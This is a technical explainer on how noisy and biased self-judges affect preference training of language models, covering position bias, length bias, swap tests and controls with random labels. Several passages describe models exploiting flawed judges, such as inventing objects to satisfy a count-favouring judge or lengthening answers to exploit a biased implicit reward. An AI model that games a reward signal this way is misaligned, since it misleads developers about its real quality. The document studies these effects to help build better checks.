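| 90% | 0.80 | About 1.6 times as many |

The effect of later training steps depends on what the model has already learned. If it keeps seeing similar comparisons with new random errors, the updates cancel on average once its implied probability of preferring the better response equals $p$. The model then still favours the better response, but less strongly than it should. Repeated passes over a small set of pairs are riskier because the model can memorise the individual mistakes.

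Errors that all favor the same trait have a different effect from random errors. Suppose two judges are each right on 59% of pairs, but one makes random mistakes while the other always picks the response that names more objects, which happens to be the better response in 59% of pairs. If "better" and "names more objects" are treated as two separate directions in which training can push the model, a push of 1 in either direction means that every pair pushes the same way.

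| Judge | Accuracy | Push towards better responses | Push towards naming more objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 59% | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Always picks the response with more objects | 59% | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The 0.03 is $0.18 \times 0.18$, and it arises because better responses in this example name slightly more objects. The other judge pushes towards longer lists of objects on every pair, so more data makes that push steadier instead of averaging it out. Once the model has named everything it can see, the easiest way to name more objects is to invent them. An agreement rate alone is not enough to distinguish these two judges.

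*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with imperfect automatic checkers, likewise concludes that the structure of the errors determines how they affect training. It adds that a model can exploit a faulty checker only if it can produce the kind of response the checker overrates.

Very noisy judgments can still be useful when aggregated. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, used a separate text-only model to check claims in hospital summaries. Only 29% of the claims it flagged with high confidence as contradicted actually were, compared with 8% of all claims. They added up the verdicts for each summary and kept pairs of summaries with very different totals but similar numbers of claims. DPO on those pairs cut the share of unsupported claims, as measured by GPT-4o,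 from 11.6% to 6.4%.

### SIMA's check against human choices

*Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* directly measures the label accuracy of a multimodal self-judge. It compares its authors' choices of the better response in 500 randomly chosen pairs with those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, prompted with and without the three visual criteria. It also tests GPT-4V using the prompt with the criteria. The last row shows the score for always choosing the second response.

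| Judge | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 | Agreement with the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors | 183 | 317 | – |
| GPT-4V with the criteria | 198 | 302 | 95.6% |
| LLaVA with the criteria | 215 | 285 | 89.8% |
| LLaVA without the criteria | 246 | 254 | 78.2% |
| Always response 2 | 0 | 500 | 63.4% |

With 500 pairs, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 87% to 92% with the criteria and from 74% to 82% without them. The improvement is therefore real on this sample, and both results are well above the trivial rule. But the model had a reference answer when it judged, and the people who supplied the human choices had also written the criteria. They do not say whether they saw the model's verdicts before labelling the pairs.

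LLaVA's mistakes also favored response 1. Without the criteria, it chose response 1 in 86 of the 317 pairs where the authors preferred response 2, an error rate of 27%. In the 183 pairs where they preferred response 1, it made 23 mistakes, or 13%. With the criteria, the two rates drop to roughly 13% and 5%, which cuts the total errors by more than half, but most of the remaining errors still favor response 1. The rates with the criteria are approximate because the published totals and agreement rate cannot all be exact.

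That lean is hard to interpret because each pair contained one greedy answer and one sampled at a temperature of 0.8, and SIMA's developers do not state which came first or whether they shuffled the order. Their algorithm generates the greedy answer first, but a worked example shows the sampled answer as response 1. If they had shuffled the order and had no preference for a position themselves, a split as uneven as 317 to 183 would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million samples. An answer's position therefore probably depended on its decoding method.

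If the greedy answer was always response 2, the authors preferred greedy answers 63.4% of the time, and a rule that always chose the greedy answer would have agreed with them equally often without using any image. In that case, LLaVA's lean towards response 1 could be position bias or a preference for the livelier sampled answers, and the data cannot distinguish between them.

Raising agreement from 78.2% to 89.8% increases $2p-1$ from 0.56 to 0.80, yet the share of captions with an invented object fell almost as far without the criteria as with them. It fell slightly further, to 40.2% instead of 40.9%, when the developers sampled at a temperature of 0.2, where the two answers should differ much less. Something common to all these runs may explain much of the reduction, possibly a tendency for greedy answers to win.

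### Agreement with GPT-4 on easy and hard pairs

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* shows how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on which pairs of responses it is tested on. The paper tests text-only judges based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaging eleven scores for each response and using a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the reference judge.

For one test, they sampled two responses per prompt, had GPT-4 compare them in both orders, and kept the 170 pairs for which it gave the same verdict both times. For the other, they sampled seven responses, took the ones that the judge under test rated highest and lowest, and asked GPT-4 whether it agreed. The self-rewarding row below shows Yuan and colleagues' method applied to the same model, with a control on length.

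| Judge | Two samples, ties count half | Two samples, ties removed | Best against worst, ties count half | Best against worst, ties removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.0% | 56.5% | 55.8% | 61.0% |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 51.5% | 51.8% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 53.0% | 53.1% | 64.4% | 78.4% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 58.6% | 61.2% | 63.4% | 76.8% |
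| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 57.4% | 59.5% | 64.5% | 79.3% |

Agreement on the two-sample pairs ranges from about 51% to 59% when ties count as half and from 52% to 61% when ties are removed. On the best-against-worst test, agreement reaches 79% with ties removed. This is partly because the best and worst of seven responses usually differ more in quality than two random samples, which are often close, and verdicts on close pairs tend to be unstable. The judge also selects the best-against-worst pairs itself, so the test covers the comparisons on which its own scores differ most.

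How ties are counted explains much of the rest. Agreement is 79.3% without ties and 64.5% with ties counted as half, which is possible only if about half of the pairs were ties. The judge had already ranked one response above the other, so most of these ties presumably came from GPT-4 changing its verdict when the order of the responses changed. The 79.3% therefore covers only the half of the pairs on which GPT-4 gave a clear verdict.

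The two-sample result is more worrying than it first appears, because the 170 pairs were only those in which GPT-4 found a consistent difference, and the smaller model detected very little of it. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about seven points either way, and most are hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-4 may also share the smaller model's preferences, in which case agreement between them would overstate the smaller model's accuracy.

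For a developer, the relevant figure is the one measured on pairs built the same way as the training pairs. Meta-rewarding trains on high- and low-scoring responses out of seven, so its best-against-worst result more closely reflects its training pairs. SIMA trains on every pair of two responses, so the two-sample figures would probably be the better guide if it didn't use reference answers.

### Did the labels cause the improvement?

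A developer can start by having people label a random sample of the pairs that will go into training. The labellers should not have designed the judge, and they should see the responses in shuffled order without the model's verdict. If accuracy is near 75%, a sample of 100 pairs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 8.5 points either way, and 500 pairs narrow it to 3.8 points. The uncertainty doubles when accuracy $p$ is converted to $2p-1$, so with 100 pairs the expected first step could be between about 0.33 and 0.67.

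Human labels have limits as well. In the hospital study, two researchers compared summaries before and after training, and their verdicts matched exactly in only 58% to 64% of cases, counting ties and similar answers. Having two people label part of the sample shows how much agreement is reasonable to expect from the judge. It is also easy to count how often the judge chooses the longer response, the greedy response or the one in a particular slot. If a simple rule like "choose the longer one" predicts most of the judge's labels, high agreement with people may just mean that people often prefer longer answers too.

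Accuracy measured this way doesn't show that the labels caused the improvement after training. To test this, the developer can train again on the same pairs, with the same settings and several random seeds, changing only the labels.

| Labels in the comparison run | What it means if the model improves just as much |
|---|---|
| A coin flip for each pair | The judge's choices were not needed |
| The longer response wins | A preference for length is enough to explain the result |
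| The greedy response wins | The decoding method is enough to explain the result |

The "greedy wins" run might do about as well as the one using the judge's labels, because greedy answers may be better on average. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* found that the quality of the chosen responses affects results more than that of the rejected ones. SIMA's ablations varied the criteria, the temperature and the amount of training, but did not replace the judge's labels with random or rule-based ones on the same pairs.

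Liu and colleagues did include a coin-flip run, with three seeds per condition. The table gives the share of unsupported claims after training, measured both by the model that labelled the pairs and by GPT-4o. The figures for the untrained model come from a single baseline in the main experiment.

| Training data | Measured by the labelling model | Measured by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 10.7% | 11.6% |
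| Random pairs with random labels | 10.3% | 10.2% |
| Selected pairs with the model's labels | 1.3% | 7.4% |

DPO on random pairs did little, so most of the improvement came from how the researchers built and labelled the pairs. But the improvement over random pairs was 9 points according to the labelling model and less than 3 according to GPT-4o. A self-judge would be even worse for measuring the effect of its own labels. The coin-flip run also drew different pairs from the same pool, so it tests pair selection and label direction together, whereas keeping the pairs fixed would isolate the effect of the labels.

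Random labels can harm or help a model in other kinds of training. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those with above-average reward. Random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

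The researchers traced this to clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model's probabilities, which they say favours habits the model already had, such as reasoning in code. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes it to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first part of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports that on a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. It adds that Shao and colleagues left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to such details, so the starting score may have been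 too low.

The dispute is unresolved, and the proposed mechanisms do not carry over directly to self-judged DPO. All these experiments used text problems with checkable answers, and the DPO loss has no clipping term. With coin-flip labels, the expected first DPO step is zero. Later steps can still have side effects, since DPO can lower the probability of both responses. Theory doesn't settle how large these effects are, but a training run with coin-flip labels can measure them.

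An improvement over the original model does not prove that the reward contained information, especially on a benchmark older than the model. The result of a control on one model also may not hold for another. The large gains in *Spurious Rewards* came from Qwen models, while Llama models improved little or got worse. The hospital study, where random pairs had almost no effect, also used a Llama model, so developers working with a vision-language model built on Qwen need to run the coin-flip control on that model.

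The random-label run should use coin flips, not the judge's labels reversed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards, because rewarding every wrong answer still depends on knowing which answers are wrong. In DPO, reversing the labels of a judge that is right 75% of the time gives labels that are right 25% of the time. This changes the expected first step from 0.50 to −0.50, whereas coin flips would make it zero.

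## Bias towards the response shown first or second

Position bias is a tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the judge's prompt. A pairwise judge reads two responses in sequence, so one always comes first. Suppose the judge compares two answers about how many mugs are in a photograph. If it picks "four mugs" when that answer comes first and "three mugs" when that one does, the order determines the label rather than the photograph.

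The usual check for this bias is the swap test, in which the judge sees the same two responses in both orders. A stable judge's A and B verdicts should trade places after the swap, and its ties should remain ties (*LLMAdBench*, 2026). In that study, eight text judges compared responses containing advertising. They failed the test on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the most stable judge failed on 24.4%.

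### Separating position from randomness

A judge may change its verdict even when the order of the responses stays the same, so a failed swap test doesn't prove position bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two text judges changed some verdicts between identical runs even at temperature 0. The control is to ask the same question twice in the same order and compare how often the verdict changes with how often it changes after a swap.

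*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested how repetition and order affect the verdicts of a text model that compares statements for political science. Repeating 493 identical requests changed 1.4% of verdicts, while swapping the order of the statements changed 8.8% in one study and 8.5% in another. In the first study, the model favoured the second statement by 3.6 percentage points. In the other, the net preference was only 0.3 points, so a judge can be sensitive to order without favouring either position overall.

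Repeats and swaps also have to be counted in the same way. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines a flip rate over $N$ identical trials as

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where the $n$ terms count each verdict. A judge that picks A 70% of the time and B otherwise has a flip rate of about 0.3 over many trials, but any two of its verdicts differ 42% of the time. The 42% is the figure to compare with a swap test, which also compares two verdicts.

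### Measurements from 2026

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five multimodal judges on 616 pairs of edited images. Each judge saw the original image, the editing instruction and two edits, and answered A, B or tie. Swapping the edits reversed 60.9% of qwen3.5-plus's verdicts, while repeating the comparison in the same order reversed 10.5%, so most of the reversals after a swap came from the change in order. For a sixth judge, qwen3-vl-32b-instruct, the figures were 45.5% and 1.2%. Other models were much more consistent, with 90% of gemini-3.5-flash's verdicts and 85% of gpt-5.5's staying the same after the swap.

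Position bias can also be large when models judge text answers about images. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on more than 60,000 preference pairs in 25 languages, showing each pair in both orders. It measured position bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. On general image questions, the difference was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 36.4 points for Qwen3-VL-4B, although their average accuracies were almost the same (62.2% and 61.9%). The average difference was also larger in other languages than in English, rising from 15.8 to 31.2 points for the InternVL-3.5 family and from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma-3.

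That measure can miss position bias. If the correct answer comes first in half of the original pairs, it also comes first in half of the swapped ones, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% both times. A small difference between the two scores therefore doesn't rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it. Comparing models on the same set of pairs is safer than comparing differences across benchmarks.

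Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *PARAPAIRAUDIOBENCH*, avoided this problem by placing the correct audio clip first in every pair that had a winner, then second in all of them. Their judges decided which of two speech clips better matched an instruction about, for example, speaking style or emphasis. SpeechJudge-7B was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the correct clip came second, so models do not always favour the first option. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was more accurate when the correct clip came first, on all five criteria.

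All of these are evaluation judges, not self-judges in training, so the figures do not directly measure the bias in any self-judged dataset. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) provides one close link because it tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model from which *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* and Shi and colleagues both started their self-judging experiments. It found that the model gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of 1,120 pairs of text answers after a swap. Picking at random among A, B and tie would give inconsistent verdicts on about 67% of pairs, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain the result.

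### Why close pairs reverse most often

The reversal rate also depends on which pairs are compared. *AesRM* (2026) reports that UniRM, a reward model that compares videos, reversed 29.9% of its preferences on one benchmark and 10.4% on another. One likely reason is that the candidates differ more in quality in some pairs than in others.

In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six text judges compare 200 school texts for readability, and grouped the pairs by how far apart teachers had rated the two texts. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the same text in both orders.

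| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Widest quarter of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |

Brocai and Becker argue that reversals on close pairs have little effect on a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and sets the log-odds that one text beats another equal to the difference $\Delta$ between their strengths. Reversing a verdict changes that pair's log-likelihood by $|\Delta|$, which is near zero for a close pair. Such errors also tend to average out when each text appears in many comparisons.

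Preference training has less of this protection. Responses sampled from one model are often close in quality, so many of a self-judge's verdicts are unstable. Each response also typically appears in only one or a few pairs. One wrong label on a close pair does limited harm, since the two responses are almost equally good. The larger risk is that many such labels are biased in the same way, for reasons unrelated to quality.

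A developer also cannot measure this bias on one task and apply the same correction to every other task. When GPT-5.4-mini gave inconsistent verdicts on the readability task, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases. Brocai and Becker found that when its verdicts on student essays were inconsistent, it favoured the first text in only 3% of cases.

### A model of position bias

A small logistic model shows what position bias does to labels. Let the log-odds of picking the better response be $a+b$ when it comes first and $a-b$ when it comes second. The number $a$ measures how strongly the judge favours the better response, and $b$ measures its lean towards the first slot. A negative $b$ means a lean towards the second. The probabilities of a correct verdict are

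$$p_1 = \sigma(a+b), \qquad p_2 = \sigma(a-b)$$

If $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$, the judge is right with probability $\sigma(1.0) = 0.731$ when the better response comes first and $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.450$ when it comes second. If the developer randomizes the order and asks the judge once, its accuracy is the average of the two, or 59%.

Now suppose the developer asks in both orders and keeps a pair only if the same response wins twice. Assuming the two verdicts are independent, the better response wins both with probability $0.731 \times 0.450 = 0.329$, and the worse one with probability $0.269 \times 0.550 = 0.148$. The rule therefore keeps 48% of pairs, and $0.329/0.477$, or 69%, of the labels on them are correct. The odds that a kept label is correct are

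$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = e^{a+b}\,e^{a-b} = e^{2a}$$

The position term $b$ cancels, so a stronger bias reduces the number of pairs kept but not their accuracy.

| Position bias $b$ | Accuracy of one verdict in random order | Pairs kept when both orders must agree | Accuracy on kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 52% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 48% | 69% |
| 2.35 | 53% | 17% | 69% |

The larger values are realistic. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates position effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5 when they judge text summaries. Negative values mean the model favours the response shown second. If these are values of $b$, the table applies regardless of their sign.

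The first two rows also show that a moderate bias lowers accuracy by less than one point when the order is random. Most of the improvement from 59% to 69% therefore comes from requiring two matching verdicts. The next table separates the effects, again with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 0.6$.

| Labelling rule | Judgments per pair | Pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict in random order | 1 | 100% | 59% |
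| Same order twice, keep if the verdicts match | 2 | 56% | 66% |
| Both orders, keep if the same response wins | 2 | 48% | 69% |

The exact cancellation depends on the two verdicts being independent. A judge at temperature 0 may instead have a nearly fixed preference within each pair, right or wrong, that affects both verdicts. In the extreme case where the two orders share all their randomness, the agreement rule keeps 72% of pairs, but only 63% of the kept labels are correct. Swapping cannot remove an error the judge makes in both orders, such as miscounting the mugs.

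### Random order and fixed order

When the order is random, position bias acts as noise and favours no kind of response on average, because each kind appears first equally often. The bias still weakens the training signal slightly. In the example, it reduces the expected first DPO step from 0.20 to 0.18 of the step that perfect labels would give.

If the order is fixed, the bias instead trains the model to produce whatever usually appears in the favoured slot. Suppose the developer always puts the answer sampled at high temperature first and the greedy answer second, and each is better in half the pairs. With the same $a$ and $b$, the judge picks the sampled answer in 64% of pairs. On a scale where 1 means that every pair pushes the model the same way, these choices push it towards sampled answers by 0.28 and towards better answers by 0.18.

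SIMA may have had this problem, because its judge leaned towards response 1 and an answer's position was probably linked to its decoding method. If response 1 was usually the sampled answer, the lean would have rewarded the kind of text that SIMA's developers thought contained more invented details. If it was usually the greedy answer, the lean would have helped to reduce those details, so a biased judge can improve benchmark results.

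Randomizing the order requires no extra compute, but it must be done separately for each pair and without regard to how the responses were produced. Shuffling the prompts does not help if the greedily decoded response always comes second.

### Agreement, averaging and slot weighting

Requiring the same verdict in both orders doubles the number of judgments. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses both orders to produce a training reward for a text model. The judge has to choose a winner in each order, and the pair counts as a tie if the two verdicts conflict.

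Discarding those conflicting pairs does not reduce the total expected push towards better responses. Per original pair, this push is the probability that the better response wins in both orders minus the probability that the worse one does. This always equals $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, the same as for one verdict in random order. In the example, both rules give 0.18 per original pair, but the agreement rule does so with fewer than half as many training pairs. The discarded pairs would have added only noise, because each response is equally likely to win them when the order is random.

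Huang and colleagues measured the effect of the rule on real judges by comparing the judges' verdicts with human preferences. VIEScore in the table is a rubric for scoring images, run here on GPT-4o. The first two columns of figures are for responses shown in a single order, where some verdicts are ties.

| Judge | Pairs decided, one order | Accuracy, one order | Pairs decided, both orders agree | Accuracy, both orders agree |
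|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 93% | 84.5% | 81% | 89.0% |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 84% | 88.5% | 77% | 91.4% |
| kimi-k2.5 | 98% | 87.8% | 79% | 92.8% |
| VIEScore | 94% | 72.6% | 64% | 82.7% |
| qwen3.5-plus | 98% | 49.9% | 31% | 36.7% |

The rule improved accuracy for four judges but not for qwen3.5-plus, whose consistent verdicts disagreed with people more often than they agreed. This means $a$ is negative in the logistic model. Training on those pairs would push the model away from what people prefer, and their consistency would make the labels look more trustworthy than they are. A developer therefore needs both a swap test and human labels for a sample of the kept pairs.

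If the developer can read the judge's probabilities for the answer letters, they can average each response's probability across the two orders instead of discarding pairs. Averaging hard verdicts would add nothing to the agreement rule, because two verdicts can only agree or split. Probabilities also show how strongly the judge favored a response in each order.

But averaging probabilities does not undo all the effects of the bias. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, showed that it removes the lean towards a slot but still makes the judge look less sensitive to quality. For responses of nearly equal quality, the apparent sensitivity shrinks by a factor of about

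$$1 - D^2, \qquad D = \tanh(b/2)$$

where $D$ is the probability of choosing the first of two equally good responses minus the probability of choosing the second. With $b = 0.6$, the factor is 0.92, so the bias makes little difference. A judge that chooses the first response 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, which leaves only 36% of its sensitivity. In one dataset of text judgments, Liu and colleagues found that averaging left Llama-4-Scout with 54% of the sensitivity they estimated after accounting for position.

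If the developer uses the average only to pick a winner, this shrinkage doesn't matter, because it pulls every preference towards 50% without moving any across it. It does matter if the developer keeps only confident verdicts or trains on the probabilities. In the logistic model, averaging the log-odds instead recovers the judge's preference $a$ exactly, since $\frac{1}{2}[(a+b)+(a-b)] = a$, though that preference may still be wrong.

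*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* combines both orders with weights for each slot. It applies the method to a meta-judge, which is the same model comparing two of its own written judgments of one response. The preferred judgments then become training data for the model as a judge. If $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the total numbers of wins in the first and second slots, the weights are

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_2}{W_1+W_2}, \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{W_1}{W_1+W_2}$$

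A win in the slot that wins more often therefore counts for less. Let $F_{mn}$ be 1 if judgment $m$ beats judgment $n$ when $m$ comes first, and let $S_{mn}$ be 1 if it beats $n$ when $m$ comes second. Otherwise each is 0. The credit that $m$ earns against $n$ is

$$\text{credit}(m,n) = \omega_1 F_{mn} + \omega_2 S_{mn}$$

The method converts these credits into Elo scores, which are ratings based on wins and losses, and pairs the highest-rated judgment with the lowest-rated one.

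Suppose the first slot wins 70% of the time, so $\omega_1 = 0.3$ and $\omega_2 = 0.7$. If $m$ wins in both orders, it gets 1 and $n$ gets 0. If the first slot wins both times, each judgment gets 0.3, and if the second slot wins both times, each gets 0.7. Two judgments whose verdicts split by position therefore always get equal credit, whatever the weights. The weights affect how much a split counts in the Elo calculation, and how much credit a win gets when the verdict in the other order is a tie or unreadable.

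A developer who collects only one verdict per pair, with the responses in random order, could also use slot weights to weight the pairs in the loss. In the logistic example, this raises the correctly labelled share of the total weight from 59.1% to 59.8%, almost the 59.9% of an unbiased judge. But it doesn't provide the extra evidence of a second verdict. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* also used weighting, and its meta-judge's position bias still grew during training.

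Another approach is to train the judge to be consistent. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) adds a penalty to a text reward model's training loss when its preference between two responses changes with their order. This can reduce the number of pairs lost to disagreement, but a judge could avoid the penalty by always choosing the longer response, so the training also needs correct labels.

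### The order of options in a scoring rubric

Judges that give scores have a related bias. Their prompts often list the possible scores in order and describe each one, which makes scoring a multiple-choice question. The judge may favour a score because of its place in the list.

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open text judges for position bias in a five-point rubric. They listed the scores in ten different orders, with each score appearing twice in each position, so an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. On summaries of news articles, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B was close to even.

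These shifts can change which responses go into a training pair. Xu and colleagues found that the order of the options changed the top-scoring response on 15% to 41% of prompts. The ranking can change because the effect depends on which scores the judge is choosing between, whereas a bias that raised every score equally would preserve the ranking. The order of the criteria also shifted scores when a prompt asked for several ratings at once, so prompts without a list of score descriptions can also be affected.

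Developers who already average repeated scores can reduce this bias without running the judge more times, by changing the order of the options each time instead of repeating one fixed prompt. Xu and colleagues compared ten judgments using one order with ten using different orders. Varying the order significantly improved correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges, and never significantly reduced it. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement from ten, and five gave about 85%.

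## Preference for longer responses

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer response regardless of its quality. Showing the judge two responses in both orders cancels position bias, but neither this nor randomising the order removes length bias, because order doesn't change which response is longer. A biased judge favours longer responses on every prompt, so training on its labels teaches the model to write more.

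### When length is a fair sign of quality

Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question. The rubric that Yuan and colleagues used rewards coverage, and a judge that follows such a rubric will often be right to prefer the longer response. The judge is biased if it still prefers the longer response when the extra text adds nothing.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effect of length from that of content using pairs of text responses in which one version is either padded with filler or cut short. Claude and GPT-4o marked down the filler but still preferred complete answers to truncated ones. Three other judges, including a Llama model, favoured longer responses regardless of content.

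Each detail a response adds about an image is another claim that may be false. Laskar and colleagues give an example with a photograph of a dog tied to a wooden bench. The shorter response describes the scene correctly, while the longer one adds an inscription that isn't on the bench. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite picked the shorter response when the text was in English, but the longer one when the same text was in French. In its explanation for the French choice, it praised the extra detail, including the invented inscription.

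### The length gap in the training pairs

Even a modest lean towards length makes the chosen responses noticeably longer than the rejected ones. Suppose a model samples two responses independently, and their lengths $L_1$ and $L_2$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The difference $L_1 - L_2$ is then normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

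$$E\,|L_1 - L_2| = \sqrt{2}\,s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s$$

If the longer response wins with probability $q$, whatever the size of the difference, the chosen response is longer by this amount with probability $q$ and shorter by the same amount otherwise:

$$E\,[L_{\text{chosen}} - L_{\text{rejected}}] \approx 1.13\,s\,q - 1.13\,s\,(1-q) = 1.13\,s\,(2q-1)$$

With $s = 100$ words and $q = 0.6$, chosen responses are on average about 23 words longer than rejected ones. If the judge always picked the longer response, the average gap would be 113 words.

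Sampling more responses per prompt widens the length gap between the chosen and rejected responses. If the judge's score and the response's length are jointly normal with correlation $r$, the longer of two random responses wins with probability $q = \frac{1}{2} + \arcsin(r)/\pi$, so $q = 0.6$ corresponds to $r = 0.31$. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring of $K$ responses with the lowest-scoring one, the expected length gap is $r\,s\,d_K$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of response length and $d_K$ is the average distance between the largest and smallest of $K$ standard normal values.

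| Responses per prompt | $d_K$ | Length gap for $s = 100$ words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 35 words |
| 4 | 2.06 | 64 words |
| 7 | 2.70 | 84 words |

The gap for two responses is 35 words in this version, compared with 23 before, because the longer response wins more often when the lengths differ greatly. Yuan and colleagues' method, which uses four responses per prompt, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, which uses seven, therefore both magnify any bias the judge has.

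Neither formula depends on why the longer response wins. If longer responses are better 60% of the time, a perfect judge creates the same gap. A developer who finds a gap in the training pairs still has to read a sample of the pairs to learn whether the extra text improved the responses.

### How much answers grow

The responses in Yuan and colleagues' experiment more than doubled in length from the first model to the third. The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

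| Model | Average length in characters | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ | 1,092 | 9.94% |
| $M_2$ | 1,552 | 15.38% |
| $M_3$ | 2,552 | 20.44% |

Yuan and colleagues caution that length may be a factor in the models' relative performance, and they list the known correlation between length and estimated quality as a limitation of their work. This matters because GPT-4 also favors longer responses. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in a response. Better models may also write more, so the correlation doesn't show how much of a win rate comes from length alone.

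AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate to address this problem. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from several inputs, including the difference in length between the two answers. It then reports the win rate that the regression predicts when that difference is zero. The win rates in the table do not include this correction.

More recent self-judged models also tend to write longer responses, though not on every task. *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, with several methods in which the model judged its own responses. The table shows the change in average response length relative to the original model.

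| Training method | Summaries | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' method | −14% | +38% |
| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | +35% | +60% |
| Online DPO with pairwise self-judging | +69% | +29% |
| SERL | +12% | +21% |

The first row shows that the same method can shorten one kind of answer and lengthen another. The second row suggests that remedies for length bias may not always work, since Ou and colleagues used that method's recommended settings, which presumably include its length control.

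### DPO's own tendency to lengthen answers

Biased labels are only one reason responses get longer. Park and colleagues found that DPO made responses much longer even when the preferred and rejected ones in the training data differed little in length. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a text-only model, on two sets of human preferences. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit post summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

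By the first formula above, gaps of this size mean the longer answer won about 52% of the time in the dialogue data and 59% in the summaries. These estimates are rough because they use the spread of lengths across each whole dataset instead of the spread among answers to the same prompt. After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average, and much longer than both the preferred and the rejected answers. Lower values of $\beta$, which hold the model less tightly to the reference model, gave longer answers.

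In a run on the dialogue data, most of the increase in length happened early. Within the first 10% of the first pass through the data, the answers became almost twice as long as before DPO. The win rate peaked at that point, and further training made the answers longer and moved the model further from its reference without improving it.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues looked at the reward implicit in DPO, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote. They concluded that the implicit reward develops a length bias outside its training data and that the model exploits this bias.

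Part of that correlation may be simple arithmetic, however. The log-ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

These terms are positive on average when a model writes its own text, because it tends to pick tokens to which it now assigns a higher probability than the reference does. Longer answers add up more of these terms, so any model that had moved away from its reference would show some correlation with length, regardless of what it had learned about length. Park and colleagues measured the doubling in length directly, so that finding doesn't depend on this argument.

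*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization is itself sensitive to length. Its modified version of DPO separates the preference for verbosity from the rest of the likelihood. This shortened outputs by 10% to 40% and improved performance.

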